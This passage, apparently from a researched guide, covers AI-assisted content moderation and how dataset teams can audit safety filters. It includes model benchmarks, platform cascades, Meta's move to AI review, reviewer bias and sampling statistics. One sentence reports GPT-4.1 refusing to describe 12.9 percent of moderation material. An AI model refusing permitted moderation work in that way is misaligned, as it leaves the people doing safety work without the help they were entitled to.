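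One study used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in a dozen languages. The videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol brands, for example, have to avoid. Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and judged that 823 belonged in their assigned category.

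The models received the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript, along with either the video file or selected frames. They answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and one "yes" was enough to flag it. The researchers turned off the providers' safety blocks where they could. The models date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
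|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The human scores may be too high, because a senior colleague measured them by checking a sample of the reviewers' decisions and may have been inclined to accept decisions already made. Still, the gap in precision is large enough that people probably were better at recognising harmless videos.

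Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did, so Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as the initial filter and having people check the videos it flags. Judging by the figures, Gemini flagged about 960 videos. Checking those at $0.65 each would cost about $620, bringing the total to about $680 instead of $974. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos were risky. If 3 percent were risky and the error rates stayed the same, people would check only about a quarter of the videos.

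GPT-4o would have been a poor first pass for violence because its recall for death, injury and conflict was only 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the other two categories.

The models also shared some mistakes. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and all six failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry costume. A vote among them would have been unanimous and wrong both times, so neither video would have reached a reviewer. In another case, a reviewer passed a video about a fictional serial killer that every model correctly flagged, and the senior colleague overruled the reviewer.

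### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), by another team with members from Zefr, describes a method meant to send people only the verdicts that were likely to be wrong. The team tested it on a set of short texts and on the same 1,500 videos.

The model outputs "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", along with a stated level of confidence. A small statistical model uses this output and the token probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, a person reviews the post.

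Any team can copy the two "inconclusive" answers into its own prompt. If the evidence is inconclusive, as with a blurred frame, the item should go to a senior reviewer. If the definition is inconclusive, the policy doesn't cover the case, so the team should add a rule instead of leaving each reviewer to guess.

The combined estimate helped some models more than others. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, it gave a correct verdict a higher score than a wrong one 93 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the token probabilities alone. On videos, this rose from 84 to 89 percent. For GPT-4o on videos, the combined estimate was no better than the token probabilities. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident but made their confidence less reliable. The method needs labelled examples, about 800 for the videos.

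The reported savings from human review are doubtful. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of a mistake. For GPT-4o-mini on videos, they report a cost of $22 when people reviewed 80 videos, against $42 without human review. But 80 reviews cost as much as 51 mistakes, and the model made only 45 in the test, so even perfect reviewers could not have saved money. The published formula appears to count the saving from each caught mistake twice, by leaving the mistake's cost out of the total and then subtracting it.

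At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only when the probability that the model is wrong is above 64 percent. In the humour team's example, a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, so sending doubtful posts to people makes more sense there.

### Cascades at TikTok

A cascade runs a fast model on everything and passes only the suspicious items to a slower one. In *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the first stage is a router that compares each new TikTok video with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops 97.5 percent of the traffic. A fine-tuned VLM with a 7-billion-parameter language model then judges the rest. The whole system needs 1.5 percent of the computing that the VLM would need to judge every video.

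In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41 percent more videos than before, and precision improved by 19 percent. In a separate test on 50,000 labelled videos, the VLM reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a conventional classifier.

The router had already selected all 50,000 videos, however, so the test can't measure how many violations it dropped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router can miss some. It is most likely to miss new kinds of harm that resemble nothing in the bank. A dataset team that copies this design should draw its labelled sample from the whole collection, before the router discards anything.

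TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has since put a larger cascade into use on all the videos on its platform. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, describe how it works:

1. A 7-billion-parameter VLM writes a caption for each video that mentions anything relevant to the platform's policies.
2. A risk filter combines the caption with the title, text visible in the video and other signals. It has a separate threshold for each policy and sends high-risk videos on.
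3. A 1-billion-parameter model decides whether to approve the video or name the policy it violates.
4. A further model looks for violations that step 3 missed. It receives the three most similar cases from a store of about 100,000 past violations that human moderators labelled.

A separate detector can learn to recognize a new trend, such as a dangerous challenge at schools, from fewer than 50 examples. It reuses the information the system has already stored about each video.

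Yang and colleagues estimate that the system reduced leakage, the violations that get through, from 0.255 to 0.146 percent. Its "overkill rate", a measure of wrongful enforcement, fell from 35.4 to 22.3 percent. Although the system is in live use, these figures come from simulations. The leakage figure also gives more weight to videos with more views. This weighting suits a platform but not a dataset, where the damage an unsafe post does doesn't depend on how many views it had.

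Looking up similar cases in step 4 raised recall on previously missed violations from 51.1 to 53.6 percent but lowered precision from 85.4 to 78.3 percent. A team that reviews every flag might accept the lower precision, but a team that deletes flagged posts automatically probably should not.

The captioning model costs about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. Its captions mentioned 54 percent of the violations in the company's own benchmark, about the same as Gemini's 55 percent. GPT-4.1's captions mentioned 36 percent, partly because it refused to describe 12.9 percent of the material. The captioning model receives only sampled frames, so it can miss a violation that appears in a single frame.

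People contribute to UNIVID mainly by correcting training captions and labelling past violations. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a company report that TikTok made about 112 million removals in six months, 93.8 percent of them without human review. That percentage does not measure how often the removals were correct.

Ye and colleagues also describe errors when a model works from a transcript instead of the audio. It can miss a threat that is clear from tone of voice, or flag alarming words from people who are obviously joking. A team that reduces videos to frames and text should expect both kinds of error.

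### Meta's shift from people to models

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to moderate Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much violating sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta also said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

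According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that Meta planned for AI to do more than 90 percent of the review for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight.

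Meta's main evidence is a set of tests in which the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. The tests were internal, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta trained the models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

Staff gave the Guardian a different account in November. They said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected this account and pointed to its test results and appeals process.

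Both accounts could be true. Suppose 95 percent of the human reviewers' mistakes were in widely used languages and 5 percent in all the others. If AI cut the mistakes in the widely used languages by 19 percent but doubled those in the others, the total would still fall by 13 percent. The staff accounts contain no error rates, and employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs may be especially critical, but they may see failures that don't show up in an average.

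Results for each language would help settle the matter. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, made a similar request in March in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including better moderation in less widely used languages, and urged Meta to publish its tests and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

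Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody would consider removing, so the figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Even 0.1 percent of 100 billion items would be 100 million. The same page reports that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives late in 2025, which shows how quickly errors can multiply in an automated system.

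### Appeals when nobody knows a post is missing

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that platforms will keep using automated moderation. It recommends that users be able to appeal, explain the context of a post and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. It also recommends that companies disclose when they use automation and audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data.

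Appeals let the person who wrote a post supply context the moderator often lacks, such as that a violent video documents a war crime. Audits can reveal when a system that does well overall fails badly for one group. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's older algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. Those algorithms predate the current models, so the figure doesn't estimate today's error rate, but it is a reason to test Arabic separately.

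A dataset team has to look for wrongful removals itself. It can't rely on appeals, because people usually don't know that it scraped their posts. The team has to record each removed post with the model's verdict and reason, and have people check some of them. It can also publish its prompt, its thresholds and the number of posts removed in each category and language, so that users of the dataset can see, for example, whether the filter removed far more Arabic posts than English ones.

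### What happens when reviewers see the model's verdict

A reviewer can correct the model only by disagreeing with it, and several experiments suggest that people disagree too rarely. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions during a deliberately ambiguous labelling task showed anchoring, meaning that their answers shifted towards the suggestions. The experiment didn't test experts or members of the community that a post concerns, who might be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

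Explanations can have the same effect. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), participants who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and with each other, than participants who didn't. High agreement between people usually suggests that labels are reliable, but here it may only mean that everyone had read the same explanation.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured how accurately annotators did a task with objectively right answers when some of the AI's pre-filled labels were wrong. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the wrong labels. This is a correlation, and more than half of the annotators didn't take the survey about attitudes to AI. Annotators did not seem to form a lasting impression of the AI's accuracy from the first few examples, so showing reviewers some obvious mistakes at the start of a shift may not keep them sceptical.

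A suggestion's effect on accuracy depends on how often it is right, and a first-pass filter's flags are often wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, 144,000 of the 240,000 posts flagged for the humour team's reviewers would be harmless. If the reviewers accepted one in ten of those wrong flags, the team would lose 14,400 harmless posts that the review was meant to save.

*Prompting in the Dark* recommends "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they rely on the AI. For example, the review tool could hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. This works less well if the queue contains only flagged posts, because reviewers already know what the model decided. Mixing in some posts the model passed would remove that clue.

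Hiding the model's entire note from reviewers also hides any warning about what is in a picture. A team could show a general content warning on every post that might be graphic, while hiding the verdict and the reason. For clear cases of gore or pornography, where the note is unlikely to mislead reviewers, the team could show it in full.

### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers can label the same content differently over time. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A dataset team that rewrites its guidelines halfway through labelling would have the same problem, and should have people relabel some early posts under the new rules before comparing the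 two halves.

Reviewers also disagree more about some harms than others. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' annotators, for example, disagreed more about stereotypes. One reviewer may therefore be enough for pornography, while posts flagged for bias need two or three.

A majority vote among reviewers can be wrong when most of them lack the relevant knowledge. Two people who don't know a dialect can outvote the only one who recognises a reclaimed slur. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for languages and dialects such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. This was partly because the datasets' builders hired too few annotators who spoke those languages, and adding more who didn't speak them would not have fixed the problem.

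Knowing why reviewers disagree helps the team decide how to settle the label. If one of them missed a small swastika in the background, a second look is enough. If both saw it and disagree about whether a historical photograph should stay, the policy needs a sentence covering such photographs, and every similar post should get the same label. Keeping each reviewer's vote as well as the final label lets the team find these cases later.

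### Reducing distress among reviewers

Automatic removal can greatly reduce how many unsafe posts reviewers see. In the humour team's example, reviewers who check every flag see 96,000 unsafe posts. If the program removes everything that scores above 0.8, they see 30,000, and the posts they no longer see are probably the most explicit. Meta gives repetitive review of graphic content as an example of work that suits AI better than people.

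Better precision alone protects reviewers much less. OpenAI's estimated 48 percent cut in flagged images, for example, would mostly remove harmless ones, so reviewers would still see about the same amount of abuse.

Some of the exposure also moves to other people. EFF notes that people who train moderation models face a similar strain to moderators. UNIVID's benchmark contains 11,476 videos that violate the platform's rules, and people refined the detailed caption for each. That work could spare many more people later if the model is good enough, but a small dataset project that labels thousands of unsafe posts to train its own filter might cause more exposure than it prevents.

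ByteDance limits how much violating content its annotators see each day and rotates their shifts. Only a small, specially trained group can see CSAM, and its members receive psychological support. Yang and colleagues describe these rules but don't measure their effect. Spence and DeMarco found a link between daily exposure and distress, which is some reason to expect a benefit.

A daily limit also affects the schedule. If five reviewers each see at most 200 unsafe posts a day, they will need 30 working days to get through the 30,000 in the middle range. Without automatic removal, they would need 96 days to get through all 96,000 flagged posts that are unsafe. A team that promises a release date before setting the limit will be tempted to raise the limit to meet that date.

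A review tool can also blur each image until the reviewer chooses to see it clearly. This is most useful when the caption or the model's note is enough to decide. It is less useful for a wound that might be stage make-up, because the reviewer has to see the detail that the blur hides. Reviewers may also make more mistakes if they avoid looking at the clear image and decide from the blurred one or the note, so the team should compare error rates with and without blurring before making it the default.

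## How much manual checking is enough?

The humour team has time for 300,000 reviews, and checking every flagged post would use 240,000 of them. Some of the remaining 60,000 should go to an audit sample, a random set of posts that people check to estimate the filter's errors. The sample has to include posts that the filter passed, because they include all the unsafe posts it missed.

### Why checking flagged posts can't give recall

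By reviewing every flagged post, the team would learn the filter's precision and find that 96,000 of the posts are unsafe. But that review wouldn't show how many unsafe posts are among the 3.76 million the filter passed, and recall depends on that number too. Recall is 96 percent if the filter passed 4,000 unsafe posts and 50 percent if it passed 96,000.

The team can estimate the missing number from a sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches for legal documents, where nobody can read everything that the search left behind. The method is to check a random sample from each pile and scale up the results:

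unsafe posts in a pile ≈ posts in the pile × (unsafe posts in the sample / posts in the sample)

recall ≈ unsafe flagged posts / (unsafe flagged posts + unsafe passed posts)

Suppose the humour team checks 1,000 flagged posts and finds 400 unsafe, then checks 4,000 passed posts and finds 26 unsafe. Scaling up gives an estimated 96,000 unsafe posts among all those flagged and about 24,400 among all those passed, so recall is about 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 86 percent. At 20 seconds a post, the checking takes about 28 hours.

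The passed posts get more of the checks because unsafe ones are rare among them. In Webber's tests with 5,000 checks, giving 20 percent to the retrieved documents and 80 percent to the rest produced an interval for recall that was close to the narrowest in most cases, but made the precision estimate less certain. A team that already reviews every flag knows its precision and can use the whole audit for passed posts.

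A small sample can badly overstate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves only 25 percent of the relevant documents, and 3 percent of the documents it doesn't retrieve are relevant. A sample of 100 unretrieved documents has about a 5 percent chance of containing no relevant ones, which would make recall look perfect. People who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to check fewer documents.

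The usual plus-or-minus formula is also unreliable when misses are rare. In simulations based on legal searches, its 95 percent intervals contained the true recall only 86 percent of the time. Webber recommends a method that starts from a weak assumption about each pile, updates it with the sample counts, and simulates the recall values that fit. Its intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time.

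### What a clean sample shows

Sometimes reviewers check a sample of passed items and find nothing unsafe. If a share *p* of the passed items is unsafe, the chance that one random item is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random items are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

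*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30.

| Items checked, none unsafe | Upper limit on unsafe share | Unsafe items per million, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A team can choose its sample size by deciding what share of unsafe posts it could tolerate among those the filter passes. To show with 95% confidence that at most one passed post in 1,000 is unsafe, it needs to check about 3,000 passed posts and find none unsafe. If it checks *n* posts and finds one unsafe, the upper limit on the unsafe share rises from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and if it finds two, to 6.3/*n*. For a given sample size, the limit is about the same whether the collection has a hundred thousand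 posts or a billion.

Qilin's final check covered 3,000 images out of 5,006,181. If the experts found nothing unsafe, the upper limit on unsafe images in the full set is 0.1 percent, or about 5,000. The true number could be far lower, even zero.

This calculation is valid only if the sample is random and the reviewers notice every unsafe image. Chen and colleagues write that they "select a subset" but don't say how. If they took several images from the same post, the sample would also contain less information than 3,000 unrelated images, because images in a post tend to be alike.

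Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. A dataset paper that reports a clean sample should likewise report how thoroughly reviewers checked it, as well as the sample size.

### Checking until a sample passes

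The Qilin team repeated its check several times until a sample passed, which is less convincing than passing on the first attempt. Suppose 0.05 percent of the images are unsafe, or about 2,500 in the whole collection. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 1.5 unsafe images on average and none 22 percent of the time. The chance that at least one sample comes out clean is 1 − 0.78³, or 53 percent, with three attempts and 92 percent with ten.

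These figures assume the team cleaned nothing between rounds. Removing only the images found in a failed sample would hardly change them, since the team would find one or two out of 2,500 each round. If the team improved the filter and ran it again on everything, the unsafe share could fall a lot, and a clean final sample would be better evidence. Chen and colleagues don't report what they changed.

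A team can allow for repeated attempts by fixing the maximum number in advance. With up to three rounds of 3,000 images and no cleaning in between, the 95 percent limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.14 percent, or 6,800 images in Qilin. Combining the results of every round is even simpler. If the team found two, one and no unsafe images in three rounds, the total would be three in 9,000. That suggests about 1,700 in the full collection, whereas the last round alone would suggest none.

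### The manual checks for mOSCAR and RedCaps

Researchers checked both the kept and the removed material for two older datasets, although neither team used a prompted VLM. Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built *mOSCAR*, a collection of web documents in 163 languages with 1.15 billion images. They ran two nudity and pornography detectors and removed every document that contained a flagged image, which eliminated 0.5 percent of the images. They then found no NSFW content in a sample of 1,000 remaining images. Of 1,000 removed images, 63.4 percent were NSFW.

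The sample contained no NSFW images, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of kept images that were NSFW. At that rate, nearly 3.5 million NSFW images could remain in a collection of 1.15 billion.

Together, the two samples also give a lower limit on recall. Out of every million images, the filter removed 5,000, of which about 3,170 were NSFW. The 995,000 it kept could include up to 2,985 more. If both samples were random, recall was therefore at least 3,170 / (3,170 + 2,985), or about 52 percent. The samples are also consistent with recall close to 100 percent. Checking about 8,500 kept images and finding none that were NSFW would have raised the lower limit to 90 percent. To get an estimate instead of a limit, the team would have had to keep checking until it found some misses.

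The 63.4 percent measures the rule for removing documents, which isn't quite the same as measuring the detectors' precision. The rule removed a harmless photograph if it shared a document with a flagged one.

To check a word-list filter for toxic text, Futeral and colleagues read 1,000 English and 1,000 French documents that it had removed. They found toxic content in 568, or 28 percent if that count covers both languages. They report no similar check of the documents the filter kept, so its recall is unknown.

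Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) provide enough information in *RedCaps* for an estimate. Their dataset contains 12 million captioned images from 350 Reddit communities. They removed 87,000 images that an NSFW detector had flagged. They manually reviewed a random 5,000 of the flagged images and found that 65 were NSFW. Most of the others were harmless pictures with pink and beige tones. They also reviewed 50,000 random images from the final dataset and found one with nudity, which showed exposed buttocks but no identifiable face.

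| Pile | Images | Checked | NSFW in sample | Estimated NSFW in pile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and removed | 87,000 | 5,000 | 65 | 1,131 |
| Kept | 12,011,111 | 50,000 | 1 | 240 |

The estimated recall is 1,131 / (1,131 + 240), or 82 percent. But the estimate of 240 is based on a single image, and would have been zero without it or 480 with one more. With Webber's recommended method, the 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 50 to 98 percent.

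The same 50,000 images gave a much better estimate of recall for the dataset's face detector, which the team used to protect privacy. Reviewers found 79 images with faces that the detector had missed. About 32 percent of its 1.2 million flags were correct, so its recall was about 95 percent, within about a percentage point. This estimate is better because the reviewers found more misses, and even a sample of 50,000 can be too small if it contains only one miss.

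Although the detector's recall is uncertain, only about 1,100 of RedCaps' 12 million images would be NSFW even at the 95 percent upper limit. That may be all a user of the dataset wants to know, but a team that plans to run the same detector on other material needs to know its recall. RedCaps was also an easy source, because Desai and colleagues chose communities devoted to subjects such as pets and food, avoided those that mainly posted memes, and dropped posts already marked NSFW. Their result is little help in estimating how many unsafe images would remain in a collection of memes.

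### Checking more posts near the threshold

In a simple random sample, most checks go to posts that are obviously safe. Posts that score just below the threshold are more likely to be unsafe ones that the filter missed. For two of the three NSFW detectors used in *MONET*, images become steadily more explicit as the score rises, and those just above the cut-off are only mildly unsafe or, for one detector, often harmless sculptures and paintings.

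In the earlier invented example, 360,000 of the humour team's passed posts score between 0.2 and 0.5, and 4 percent of them are unsafe. The other 3.4 million score below 0.2, and 0.28 percent are unsafe. Suppose the team checks 1,100 posts from the first group and 2,900 from the second:

| Score | Posts | Checked | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 360,000 | 1,100 | 44 | 14,400 |
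| Below 0.2 | 3,400,000 | 2,900 | 8 | 9,400 |
| Total | 3,760,000 | 4,000 | 52 | 23,800 |

The team has to scale up each group separately, a step called weighting. If it applied the overall rate of 52 in 4,000 to all the passed posts, it would estimate about 49,000 misses, twice the true number. With weighting, the margin of error is about 16 percent smaller than for 4,000 checks spread evenly. An even sample would need about 1,700 more checks to match that margin.

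Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a continuous version of this method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how a post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. A dataset team can leave out the views, since each post counts once, and use:

selection weight = score^γ + ε

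The exponent γ (gamma) controls how strongly the sample favours risky posts. The small constant ε (epsilon) ensures that even posts with a score of zero can be chosen. To calculate the result, the team divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, so a post that was four times as likely to be chosen counts a quarter as much. At Pinterest, including the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

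Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, but raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1. In the humour example, if the team checked only 100 posts with scores below 0.2, each would represent 34,000 posts, so finding a single unsafe one would add 34,000 to the estimate.

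Other methods adjust the sample during the audit. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) updates each item's chance of selection as reviewers' labels come in, and is designed for cases as rare as one in a million. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) chooses items according to the model's predictions and is meant for rare categories and very small labelling budgets. Both need more programming than the two-group sample, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

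A team can also use a second filter to help choose which images to check. Friedrich and colleagues ran three other safety models on the images that LlavaGuard had passed, and the models flagged 1.2, 2.1 and 12.5 percent of them. Many of these flags may be false alarms, but a team could put the flagged images in a separate group and check a larger share of them. It would still have to check some images that every model had passed, because the models may all miss the same kinds of unsafe images.

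Searching for posts similar to known unsafe ones, as in the Bluesky and *MONET* checks, is another good way to find misses, but the results can't be extrapolated to the whole collection. A team should remove or relabel these misses but leave them out of the error estimate, unless it treats the search results as a separate group and also samples the remaining posts.

### Separate samples for languages and types of harm

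An overall sample can hide a group in which the filter does badly. Suppose 5 percent of the humour team's posts are in Arabic. A random sample of 3,000 passed posts would contain about 150 of them, and if all 150 were safe, the upper limit for Arabic would be 3/150, or 2 percent, twenty times the limit for the whole sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three to age and gender groups in the same way. *mOSCAR*'s 1,000 clean images average about six for each of its 163 languages, too few to show anything about most of them.

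A team that wants a limit of 0.3 percent for Arabic needs 1,000 clean checks of Arabic posts. Doing this for every language would take a lot of work, so the team could group the smallest ones and report that it can't give a separate limit for each. *TSHA* (2026), which tests how well VLMs assess safety hazards, similarly checked its annotations with a 10 percent sample that covered each data source and question type, so that common images did not crowd out rarer material such as generated videos.

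A team knows each post's language before the audit, but it doesn't know which of the passed posts contain bias, because the filter found none in them. If the filter gives a score for bias, the team can sample more heavily from posts with high scores. It can also ask reviewers to label each post for all four harms, so that one audit can give a separate estimate for each. If the sample contains 20 missed insults and one missed case of gore, the team has a usable estimate for insults but not for gore.

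### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

When unsafe posts are rare, even a few false alarms by reviewers can distort the result. Suppose 0.64 percent of the passed posts are unsafe, as in the humour example, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of those but also label 0.4 percent of the safe posts as unsafe. They will label about 0.97 percent of the passed posts as unsafe, and the team will estimate 36,500 misses instead of 24,000.

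If the team knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the result with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the reviewers' recall and *f* is their false-alarm rate. In the example, (0.0097 − 0.004) / (0.90 − 0.004) gives 0.0064, the correct share. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when *f* is at least about a tenth of the reported share. They estimate *r* and *f* on posts drawn the same way as the main sample, because a set of clear examples would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

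The formula can't help when reviewers find no unsafe images in the sample, because there is no count to correct. But if reviewers recognise only 80 percent of unsafe images, the rule of three becomes 3 / (0.8 × *n*). For Qilin, the upper limit would rise from about 5,000 images to 6,300. A team can estimate its reviewers' recall by mixing known unsafe posts into the audit without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

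Reviewers can differ greatly in how many problems they catch. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether treatment had caused harm in medical cases. With no known correct answers, a statistical model estimated each reviewer's recall from the pattern of agreement, and the estimates ranged from 6 to 93 percent. Medical cases are very different from memes, but one careless reviewer could make any audit find too few errors. Estimated error rates can also differ widely when reviewers agree on most items. In *TSHA*, two auditors agreed on 95 percent of the items, but one put the rate of wrong labels at 1.10 percent and the other at 4.26 percent, nearly four times as high.

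A search tool can also limit what reviewers find. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined a random 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion samples in CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp. A keyword search picked out possible résumés, and the researchers confirmed 168 that belonged to people with a public online presence. From this they estimated that the full collection contains 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for résumés the keyword search missed, so the researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound.

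An audit that uses a VLM in place of people has the same limitation. Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily samples, which cuts the cost of labelling by about 95 percent, and checks the model against majority votes of three people. A dataset team could do this to measure how common unsafe posts are, but to measure the filter's recall it needs people to check at least part of the sample. If the filter and the auditing model both miss a racist joke, the audit will count the post as safe and overstate recall.

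### What a dataset paper should report

According to a checklist reproduced in *Pix2Fact* (2026), authors of scraped datasets should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. *Pix2Fact* answers in one sentence, stating that PhD-level experts manually checked every image. For a collection too large to check in full, a useful description would include:

- the model version, the full policy and the threshold
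- the number of items flagged, passed and left without a verdict
- the number checked from each pile, how the team chose them, and how many were unsafe
- an interval for recall and for the unsafe share that remains, with the weights if some items were more likely to be chosen
- the result of every round of checking, including failed ones, and what changed between rounds
- separate results for each main language and type of harm
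- how many people judged each item, how often they disagreed, and how the team measured their errors
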